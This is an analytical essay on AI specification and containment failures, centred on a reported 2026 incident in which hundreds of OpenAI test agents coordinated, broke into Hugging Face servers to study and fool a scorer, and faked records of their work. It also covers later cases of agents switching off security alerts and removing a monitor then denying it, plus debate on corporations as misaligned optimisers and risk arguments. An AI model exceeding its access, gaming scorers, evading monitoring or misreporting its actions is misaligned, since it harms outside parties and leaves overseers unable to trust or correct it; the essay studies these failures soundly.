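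Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness did not allow a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. On 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave other agents a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some acted as managers, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. On 11 July the group targeted Hugging Face, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been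 active on the message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It had worked out that AI agents were responsible, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 of their actions, but it did not know whose model they were using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI found out on 20 July, a day after an alarm about suspicious activity on its own systems. By then its agents had also gained full control of one of the company's research clusters.

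#### What the agents were after

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how their work would be scored, whereas Schneier and Raghavan write that the model broke in "to steal the answers". The agents had worked out early on how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to check the record of their work and reject any flag they had not earned in the intended way. So hundreds of agents tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

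Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several reasons, and these were the most common:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
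| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the software classified about 60% under the scorer and about 30% under solutions or records. The investigators warn that these two are often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the classifications in detail. OpenAI's account emphasises looking up solutions more. The difference matters little to the wider dispute, because both were ways to pass without doing the task.

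The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct, so the attack gained them nothing, and they could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

#### Was it a specification failure?

That last fact makes it hard to use the incident as a modern version of the Midas story. Each agent was instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail, but the agents ignored these instructions. The attack also did not raise their scores. On a strict reading of the second question, the incident was a malfunction.

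But a strict reading leaves out why the agents went to Hugging Face. They were searching very hard for a passing score, and the search did the damage even though it failed. The specification failure is easier to see in the research model's training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to this model and found that complicated forms of cheating became more common as the run went on, and that training then reinforced them. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. All four conditions hold there, since the reward went up and the model learned to copy when the company wanted it to learn to build. In July, agents with such habits were given tasks they could not solve honestly, on a system from which they could reach the internet. OpenAI says only that the training may have contributed,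 and the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI's findings also allow a rough check of whether less optimisation pressure would have meant less harm. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove most of the incident, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. This is consistent with a specification failure, but also with the more mundane explanation that an agent running for days has more time to come across a message board.

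Some of the behaviour doesn't look like score-seeking of any kind. Under pressure from other agents, agents that were running out of time took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to gather information for the others. One agent with a very large budget left worried that it was throwing away its chance, but agreed after the others insisted. The investigators saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the group without contributing. Neither Bostrom's paperclip machine nor the call centre's staff would behave like this. OpenAI suspects that the agents learned to communicate in training where they were meant to work in teams, and then did it where they weren't supposed to. This resembles the accidents Amodei and colleagues describe in which the objective is right but the learning goes wrong.

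#### The warnings OpenAI missed

The containment failure needs less interpretation. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the system they were using to communicate. On 4 July, their activity overloaded it, and OpenAI's security staff investigated, rebuilt it and let the tests resume. The managers in charge of that response did not know about the messages or understand their importance. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

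Luck was also part of why the attack faded when it did. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest of the agents the next day.

#### How much the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They estimate that these records cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. They accepted no fee, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

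OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions with the investigators in advance. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how well the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove confidential material, and it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. They state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

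A more unusual weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading, because the three investigators could not read over a thousand records that each run to millions of words or word fragments. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators did not catch them lying, but doubted that they would have noticed a lie.

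This matters most for the findings about concealment. At least a fifth of the agents were clearly interested in altering the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small and obvious trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer. They also often wrote about getting past automatic security checks. Signs of any intent to hide from people were rare and weak. That finding is reassuring only to the extent that GPT-5.6 Sol reported honestly and would have recognised a subtler attempt.

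### From September to November

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI then began to publish reports of incidents under a new disclosure process. It reported six in mid-September, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). One of them involved removing an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

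Later disclosures involved more outsiders. On 25 September, OpenAI said that more than 50 images belonging to ChatGPT users had appeared online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The next day, Elliott and Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access over the summer to websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department. Both agencies said that no private data had been exposed. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Such delays weaken the argument that people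 catch these failures in time.

*DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną*, a Lithuanian news report from tv3.lt, describes two further cases from October, both in OpenAI's own programming work. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system was told not to send any messages through the office chat program. It took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the company's security team. Three days later, an agent copying code from another project removed the tool that was monitoring it, and afterwards told the programmer that it had not done so.

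Of the agent incidents, the first of these is most like a genie's literal obedience, since an alert is a kind of message and the agent's instructions forbade messages. The second is harder to explain that way, because nobody seems to have given an order that would cover removing the monitor, and a literal-minded agent would have no reason to deny having removed it. The removal could still have been a copying accident, followed by the ordinary kind of false statement that language models make. OpenAI said it had no convincing explanation yet and was trying to determine whether the models had followed instructions too zealously or had some tendency to avoid oversight.

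#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for public nuisance and unfair competition. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and disclosed only 27 of these cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The headline presents the 80 cases as an admission by OpenAI, but the article attributes the figure to the complaint.

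Several other allegations concern what managers knew. The state says that on 27 June a monitoring tool warned that agents were looking for security weaknesses, and that OpenAI assumed this was part of the test and continued. It also says that agents entered a foreign government's health databases. On 20 September an agent escaped during a training session, and five days later OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training and testing of its most advanced models. The state alleges that the pause lasted only five days. No court has yet tested any of this. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and argues that every large developer faces the same risks.

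"Loss of control" has a weaker meaning in the complaint than in the debate about advanced AI. OpenAI stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though it took far too long. If the allegation is correct, most of the 80 cases would be containment failures.

The reported totals are also hard to compare. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. An incident under review may turn out to be an agent that tried to access a system, was blocked and stopped trying. The totals of tens of thousands, 80 and 27 probably differ more because of what each party counts than because of what the agents did.

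### Which failures, and where

The four questions, with containment added, give these results for the incidents whose circumstances are known best:

| Incident | Setting | Did pursuing the objective cause the harm? | Did the limits around the system fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Public product | Probably | No |
| Gym booking | Customer's agent | Yes, if the user did not want it | Probably |
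| Deleted database | Customer's agent | Unclear | Probably |
| Security alerts switched off | OpenAI's own programming | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring tool removed | OpenAI's own programming | Unclear | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Evaluation | Yes, though scores did not rise | Yes |
| Escape of 20 September | Training | Unclear | Yes |

The Hugging Face incident and the switched-off alerts each combine a specification failure with a containment failure, and the gym booking probably does too. Four of the seven incidents happened outside ordinary customer use, as did all 80 that California alleges, which according to the complaint occurred in OpenAI's internal tests. GPT-4o's flattery, the best-documented failure in a public product, did not involve an agent.

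That pattern could mean that agents are much safer in customers' hands. Companies keep safeguards in their products that they switch off for some tests, and few customers would pay for an agent to work on one impossible task for days. But the pattern may also come from differences in monitoring. OpenAI can search the full records of its own agents, and it now publishes some of what it finds. A small business whose agent deletes a file or invents a result may never notice, and has no reason to tell anyone if it does. The two settings also overlap. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale to the public when it took part in the attack, and models keep what they learn in training when they are released as products.

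### The word "rogue"

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He thought it was finding out, rather cautiously, what it could do. Most headlines about these incidents call the agents rogue, which suggests that they had turned against the people running them, but Hugging Face's staff did not describe them that way.

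Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, and Eryk Salvaggio, a technology writer, stress the human choices behind the incidents and the flaws in the tests. The Hugging Face case gives their view a good deal of support. People set the agents impossible tasks, switched off safeguards, trained the main model to be persistent, gave the agents enough budget to run for days and restarted the tests after a security alarm. The strongest evidence is the share of the discussion taken up by unsolved tasks, which suggests that most of the agents would never have looked for help if their tasks had been solvable.

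Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses instead that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not wanted. The records support his view too. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it would have been a form of manipulation, so the model could recognise a limit and keep to it, though it rarely did. A search of all the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

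The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can be at fault for leaving a weakness and it can still matter that 700 agents exploited it. But they lead to different remedies. If flawed tests were the main cause, repairing them should end most of the trouble. The October incidents are evidence against that, because they arose in routine programming three months after the attack, and nobody has reported that they involved an impossible task. They don't count against the broader point about human choices, since somebody at OpenAI had given a programming agent the power to switch off security alerts.

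Another critique, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, faults OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic and for leaving almost all of the agents' own reasoning out of its technical report. The first complaint is a little unfair, because OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and named the models' misaligned behaviour as a cause alongside its own security failures.

Calling the agents "rogue" is misleading if it means that they had a secret purpose of their own. The investigators found hundreds of agents trying to pass a test and making little effort to hide this from people. Calling the attack an ordinary malfunction is also misleading, because agents noted in their written reasoning that they were exceeding their instructions. That reasoning may be a poor guide to what drives these models, in which case there is little evidence for either description.

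OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders look for better evidence. On the day California sued, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, examining whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers and whether any model has tried to do so during internal use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but objected that they will get less access than an employee would have, which is what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

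## The comparison of corporations with misaligned AI

A company can be seen as an optimising system because it searches for ways to raise its profit. Several writers have concluded that people have lived for centuries with something like misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intend.

Tim Maly made the comparison in 2013, in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. He had read about an imaginary AI that is rewarded whenever people press a button to approve its answers, until it kills everyone and arranges for the button to be pressed non-stop. Maly thought we already had a machine like that. In his view, the pursuit of profit had added a lot of value to the world, but perhaps only because what was profitable had long been close to what helps people. Then firms became strong enough to reshape the planet to suit themselves. Gao and colleagues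 measured a similar rise and fall in chatbots, but Maly had no measurements showing that the benefits of pursuing profit had peaked. He called his thoughts hasty and in need of about a million caveats.

The novelist Charles Stross (2018) took the idea further in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in which he calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They have goals, and they can replace any employee much as a body replaces its cells. Whatever a company sells, it has to bring in revenue or go bust. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same means, such as money. Companies usually earn revenue by selling things, but influencing the rules is sometimes easier. Regulators are supposed to stop them, but many regulators come from the industry they oversee, and the law is slow. The European rule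 on website cookies arrived in 2011, when other ways of tracking people were already widespread.

As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. A company adjusts its behaviour to raise its profit.
2. Profit is not the same as human welfare, and pursuing it sometimes harms people.
3. Large companies can do things that no individual can, and they often manage to weaken the rules that restrain them.
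4. Therefore, powerful optimisers with the wrong goal already exist.

The first premise is a simplification. Stross concedes that companies also expand for the sake of it and indulge the people who run them. But the premises are roughly true, and most of the disagreement is about what the conclusion implies for AI.

### One comparison, three conclusions

People who fear AI can use the comparison to argue that the problem is real, because if the law struggles to restrain slow optimisers, it will do worse against fast ones. Stross makes this argument about AI that develops too quickly for the law, although he saw little sign that human-like AI was coming. The comparison is still in use. In *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, Mishra (2025) counts Stross's talk among the few pieces of writing that made him rethink a subject.

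Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, used the comparison to argue that fear of AI is a distraction. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to wonder why such a clever machine would never stop to ask whether this was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations don't ask either, because the market doesn't reward the people in charge for asking. He thought technology billionaires expected a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they behaved that way themselves. He worried instead about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

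The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligences would have things in common, since both are non-human optimisers, but he thought it very odd to dismiss one because it resembles the other. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

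Alexander is right that Musk's fear could be correct even if it came from his own habits as a businessman. Chiang also doubts the fear because the best AI of 2017 could play Go but couldn't cook scrambled eggs in a stranger's kitchen. That reason is less convincing now, as is Ng's point about translation software. Chiang's complaint about corporate power doesn't depend on it, and a person can worry about both corporate power and misaligned AI.

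In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly thinks the comparison can teach people how to govern AI. He points out that companies already have human overseers, who often fail. He blames share options, which let executives and directors gain from the pursuit of profit they are supposed to restrain. O'Reilly wants governments to register powerful AI models and to require regular disclosures and audits, as they do for public companies. He also wants developers to train models to balance several goals. These proposals assume that AI will be about as easy to inspect and correct as a company, which the comparison can't establish.

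### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, turned the comparison against the standard argument for AI catastrophe. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, first sets out that argument in three steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction):

1. If people build AI systems more capable than any human, each of them will probably be goal-directed. Such systems are useful, and training may produce them even if nobody intends it.
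2. The outcomes these systems seek will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to give a machine the right goals, and most other goals give it a reason to control everything.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, they will take control of the future from people, either quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

Grace then applied the same argument to corporations. Companies also profit from being goal-directed. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly human values, and one that pursued only revenue might do well for a time before it had enough influence to harm society openly. Companies can do things far beyond any individual's ability, and they use their resources to gain more. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations to take the future from us. They do cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end humanity.

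Something must therefore be wrong with the argument or missing from it. Grace suggested that companies might be safe because they are made of people who can restrain them, because they aren't clever enough, or because they don't pursue their goals consistently enough. But then the original argument should mention these conditions and explain why they won't apply to AI. She still considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she couldn't see how anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

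Stross believes that corporations have captured democratic institutions, which would mean that the corporate catastrophe is just slow, with the gradual version of step three well under way. His claim seems exaggerated, since by his own account regulation gave us seat belts, crumple zones and cleaner cars, which one would not expect from governments that had lost control.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that the argument for AI risk needs revising and offer a new version. In their version, people will keep building more capable AI until some system can overpower humanity. Companies have no clear way to become that powerful, because each contains only a small share of humanity and its members want different things and coordinate badly.

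That answers Grace's objection, but it makes the argument depend on a forecast that AI will become more powerful than everyone else combined before anyone learns to control it. Corporate misconduct is no evidence for that forecast, so people who accept this answer can't also cite Wells Fargo or Volkswagen as a preview of the catastrophe.

### Would the same restraints hold for AI?

The online encyclopaedia Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* lists many ways in which a company differs from a paperclip machine. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, covers some of the same points. Several of these differences exist only because people still do most of a company's work. Stross noticed in 2017 that firms were increasingly automating that work, and AI agents can take the automation much further.

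The most important difference may be that a company depends on its staff. Arbital grants that tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards the public, but even their employees would object to being turned into paperclips. A company seldom acts against the personal interests of everyone who owns it, runs it and works for it, which protects well against human extinction but poorly against ordinary harm to outsiders. Employees can also warn the public, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook, whereas none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human. A firm that replaced most of its staff with agents would lose much of this restraint unless developers trained the agents to refuse harmful work and report it.

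Companies are also limited by how clever their people are. Boeing can design a better airliner than any single engineer could, because the work divides into parts. Strategy is harder to divide among people. In 2010, a company could have picked its best Go player to compete, but a thousand colleagues would hardly have improved that player's moves.

Miles illustrates this with a simple model. Each person suggests one idea, and the company uses the best one. The quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best idea scores about 111 on average with two people, about 150 with 100 people, and about 165 with 1,000 people, so the last tenfold increase in staff adds only 15 points. (Miles quotes lower figures, but the figures here follow from his assumptions.) Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and a manager has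 to recognise the best one. A committee would probably have rejected the move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which a commentator took for a mistake but which more or less won the game.

This limit would still hold once firms used AI agents if managers had to understand every plan before approving it, but it would weaken if profits from earlier plans led them to approve ones they didn't understand. Firms can also do great harm without superhuman ideas. One of O'Reilly's examples is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied to limit the warnings to doctors.

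Another difference is speed. Miles compares a company to a computer disk sent by post, which can carry far more data than an old dial-up connection but takes days to arrive. A company gets through a lot of work but reacts slowly, and he thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control it. Even then, governments don't always succeed. Uber was eight years old when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. In financial trading the difference in speed has already disappeared, as Knight Capital found. It would shrink in other industries as agents took over decisions, though a new factory would still take years to build.

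A growing company has to hire people, who misunderstand one another and compete for promotion. An AI system could add copies of itself whenever it got more computing power, so a firm that ran on agents could expand as fast as it could rent computers. Arbital predicts that such copies would cooperate perfectly. The Hugging Face attack gives this some support, since hundreds of agents, nearly all running on the same model, worked together with no sign of freeloading. But they were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist, so cooperating well did not stop them from misjudging their situation.

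Arbital adds that companies rarely try to improve how they think and can't redesign their executives' brains. An AI system might be able to improve its own algorithms. Handing work to AI agents would give most firms only part of that advantage, since they would have to wait for an AI company to release a better model.

The law restrains companies partly by threatening individuals. An executive may decide against a profitable crime for fear of prison, because the company would get most of the profit and the executive would serve the sentence. O'Reilly's point about share options suggests that this deterrent is weaker than it should be, because the same people often gain from letting the company misbehave. AI agents would weaken it further, because a court can't imprison an agent and a manager could often say truthfully that nobody had told it to break the law. The deterrent's strength therefore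 depends more on legislation than on the technology, since legislators could make managers liable for whatever their agents do.

Finally, every company has to deal with rivals, trading partners and governments. People disagree about whether a powerful AI system would have equals. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI project with a two-month lead over the next one. If the project's system can improve itself very quickly, two months might be enough to put it far ahead of the others. If progress is slower, there will be many systems of similar ability, and they may keep one another in check as companies do.

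Handing work to AI agents could make firms less independent of one another, even though it wouldn't reduce their number. If a thousand companies used the same three or four models, a fault in one model could affect hundreds of them at once. Competition between AI agents may also restrain them less than it appears to, as happened with the pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues.

If firms hand over most of their work to AI, a corporation will be a group of AI systems pursuing profit, with a bank account and legal rights, and no longer just an analogy for AI. The fact that companies run by people haven't destroyed humanity would then be much weaker evidence that companies will stay safe.

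### Governments, conquerors and hired armies

Another reply to Grace is that she chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and the worst dangers should come from the most powerful organisations. Governments have built nuclear arsenals, which many people regard as a grave danger to humanity, and have apparently come close to using them more than once. Companies may look harmless partly because governments don't allow them such weapons. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, so this reply doesn't settle whether the record of human organisations supports the argument for AI risk.

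Extending the comparison to governments weakens Grace's objection, because governments have a much worse record than companies. But it gives less support to the fear of badly specified goals. Governments built nuclear weapons deliberately, to defeat or deter their enemies, and the weapons do what their designers intended. China's Great Leap Forward is closer to a specification failure. Officials competed to report good figures, while impossible production targets helped cause a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

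The famine is one of dozens of cases that the economist James Miller collected in a 2026 essay. He describes thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with events in which he sees the same pattern. He cites Pizarro, who overthrew the Inca Empire with a few hundred Spaniards, to show what a more capable group can do to a weaker one. He cites the Praetorian Guard, which was supposed to protect Rome's emperors but murdered one and auctioned the throne, as a warning about hired power. He also includes cancer cells, doping in sport and the fungus that takes over the bodies of ants.

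Miller wanted to show that fears about superintelligence follow patterns that already occur in the world. Several of his cases happened more or less as he describes them, which is enough to refute anyone who claims that such things never happen. Other cases are weaker, such as the giant Soviet nails, which probably come from a cartoon. Many of his conquerors wanted land and gold from the start, so they show what the strong can do to the weak, but not whether an AI system would end up with goals like theirs.

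The list can't show how likely any of this is, because Miller looked only for cases that matched. Other cases would not fit the essay. The Swiss Guard has protected popes since 1506, and most of its members died defending the pope when Rome was sacked in 1527. In 1528 the Spaniard Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 400 people. He led about 300 of them inland, far more than the 168 soldiers with whom Pizarro began his conquest, and only four of that party survived. A determined writer with all of human history and biology to choose from could also find thirteen sets of precedents for the view that powerful newcomers turn out well. Alexander makes a similar point by inventing silly parallels, such as that physicists came up with black holes because physics departments suck up all the money.

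A better test would define the group first and then count every member. For example, a historian could list every palace guard in one region over a thousand years and calculate what share turned on their rulers. People would still disagree about how closely an AI system resembles a palace guard.

Grace's argument comes much closer to this standard because it covers all companies, not just the notorious ones. Millions of companies have pursued profit, and none has destroyed humanity. But Jenner and Treutlein argue that the danger begins when a system can overpower everyone else, and no company has ever come close to that. If they are right, we can learn very little from companies about the first system that could.

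## How far present failures support concern about advanced AI

Companies run by people may reveal little about a machine that could overpower everyone, but failures in AI systems themselves might reveal more. Suppose that specification failures occur now (claim A) and share a mechanism with the failures people fear (claim B). To treat them as evidence that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe (claim C), someone still needs four premises:

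1. The gap between objective and aim persists as AI improves.
2. More capable systems exploit the gap more.
3. People and institutions don't correct the failures fast enough to keep up.
4. The harm can become irreversible.

The argument requires all four premises to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that their probabilities are 80%, 70%, 50% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier premises are true. The probability that all four are true is then 8.4%. Certainty about the first premise would raise this only to 10.5%, while certainty about the fourth would raise it to 28%. Most published examples of specification gaming concern the first premise, so more of them could not raise the combined probability by much. This probability excludes other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse.

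### What bears on each premise

The first premise has the best support. Economists have good reasons to expect contracts to be incomplete, and OpenAI rewarded flattery even though its own guidelines discouraged it. Models that reliably filled in the limits people forget to state, as a sensible employee does, would be evidence against the premise.

To test the second premise, researchers have to give weaker and stronger systems the same flawed objective. Pan and colleagues found that larger agents sometimes did much more damage, while Gao and colleagues found little difference between two sizes of chatbot. Greater ability can also help people. A clever recruit at the call centre would find more ways to game the bonus, but would also be better at guessing what the company wanted. A more capable model is therefore probably better able to exploit a bad objective, but not necessarily more inclined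 to do so.

Evidence on the third premise mostly concerns how long people take to notice and repair a failure, and whether it comes back. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, but it missed weeks of warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

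The fourth premise has the least evidence, because people have regained control after every known incident. According to Chin and colleagues, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) assesses a loss of control by its severity and persistence. The distinction is useful here because a break-in can be severe and still end within a week. Researchers can look for indirect evidence of persistence, such as whether a system could survive an attempt to remove it, or whether a company could still operate if it switched off its agents.

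### How much one incident should change a belief

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the worrying view, that developers are on course to build a system nobody can correct, and 80% to the reassuring view, that people will keep correcting AI systems in time. Then hundreds of agents break out of a test and into another company's systems. Suppose an incident like this was 90% likely if the worrying view is right and 60% likely if the reassuring view is right.

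Of 100 imaginary worlds, 20 fit the worrying view, and the incident happens in 18 of those. It also happens in 48 of the 80 worlds that fit the reassuring view. The worrying view is therefore true in 18 of the 66 worlds with an incident, so someone who gave it a 20% chance beforehand should now give it about 27%. The increase is small because the incident, though alarming, was likely under either view.

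The 60% is not absurdly high. According to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), companies had deliberately removed safeguards in every case under discussion in mid-September. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that little about the hack was new and asks why this one made such an impression. Someone who already expected such an event should not change her mind much when it happens.

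A summer without an incident would have given her stronger evidence. With the same numbers, no incident happens in 2 of the worrying worlds and 32 of the reassuring ones, so her belief would have fallen to about 6%.

Now suppose agents repeatedly defeated serious containment, a result that was 50% likely if the worrying view is right and 10% likely if the reassuring one is. It would happen in 10 of the 20 worrying worlds and 8 of the 80 reassuring ones, so seeing it would raise her belief in the worrying view to about 56%. Such a result might come from laboratory tests that harmed nobody, and would probably get less press than the Hugging Face case did.

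Somebody would have to define a "serious" barrier before the tests began, or sceptics could say after every escape that the barrier was poor.

Counting incidents doesn't solve the problem either. Ten independent incidents, each as informative as the first, would raise her confidence in the worrying view from 20% to about 94%. But the incidents of 2026 were far from independent, because they came from a few companies with similar training methods. Once the first had happened, a second might have been 95% likely if the worrying view was right and 90% likely if the reassuring one was. The second incident would then raise her confidence only from 27%, where the first had left it, to 28%.

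### Catastrophe without a sudden takeover

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), written while he was a safety researcher at OpenAI, describes two ways an AI catastrophe could happen. Many people picture a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise, which Christiano thinks is unlikely.

In his first story, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. A police force, for example, wants less crime, but it measures reported crime and how safe people feel. With weak tools, it may have to prevent crime to improve those figures, but with powerful ones, it may find it easier to discourage complaints and reassure the public. If most institutions do the same, people gradually lose their influence over the future.

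Christiano's story applies the two-task model to a whole society, so the studies of schools and hospitals bear on it directly. In Chicago and England, though, outsiders could uncover the damage with a second measurement that nobody had been optimising. For Christiano's story to happen, such measurements would have to fail too, perhaps because AI also writes the inspection reports. The studies don't show that happening across a society.

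In Christiano's second story, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence. A program that sought influence would have a reason to perform well while developers were watching, because good performance would get it deployed. Developers could not tell it from an honest program by its results. Christiano expected such patterns to cause sudden breakdowns once people depended on the programs.

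He explained how this could become irreversible in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. If people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, anyone who wanted to reverse the change would have no other workforce to turn to, and the AI workers could stop the attempt. This supports the fourth premise only if people let themselves become that dependent, so it relies on a forecast of human behaviour as well as of AI.

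In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive risks, which involve a sudden takeover, and accumulative risks, in which manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse. On her account, present harms can be the early part of a catastrophe as well as evidence about one. The second premise then matters less, since no single system has to be especially capable, and the third matters more.

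Her hypothesis is hard to test because almost any harm can count as a contribution. It would help to know whether societies are recovering more slowly from comparable shocks. One quick recovery, such as the market's after the Flash Crash, isn't enough to tell.

Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* applies similar reasoning to delegation. Each decision to hand a task to an agent can be sensible, but together they can leave people with formal authority and little effective control. For example, a hospital manager who had to approve 500 agent decisions a day would need more than eight hours at a minute each, so she might start approving them unread.

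*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and the potential for this has existed for a long time. Loss of control then becomes easier to find but less alarming, because, as Chin and colleagues accept, people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. The hospital manager has lost control of her agents' decisions, but the hospital's board can still replace both her and the agents.

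### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known critics of the inference from present failures to catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), they compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform society but regard it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

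Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the third premise. They think a new capability takes years to affect society, because companies must develop products and organisations must change, and that this delay gives people many chances to intervene. Scott Alexander objected that AI might rapidly improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a better design would not remove them.

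In the same reply, a 2025 guide to their essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, "not when it is developed", and that controlling AI without first aligning it did not "even seem particularly hard". But the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before anyone had released the main model involved.

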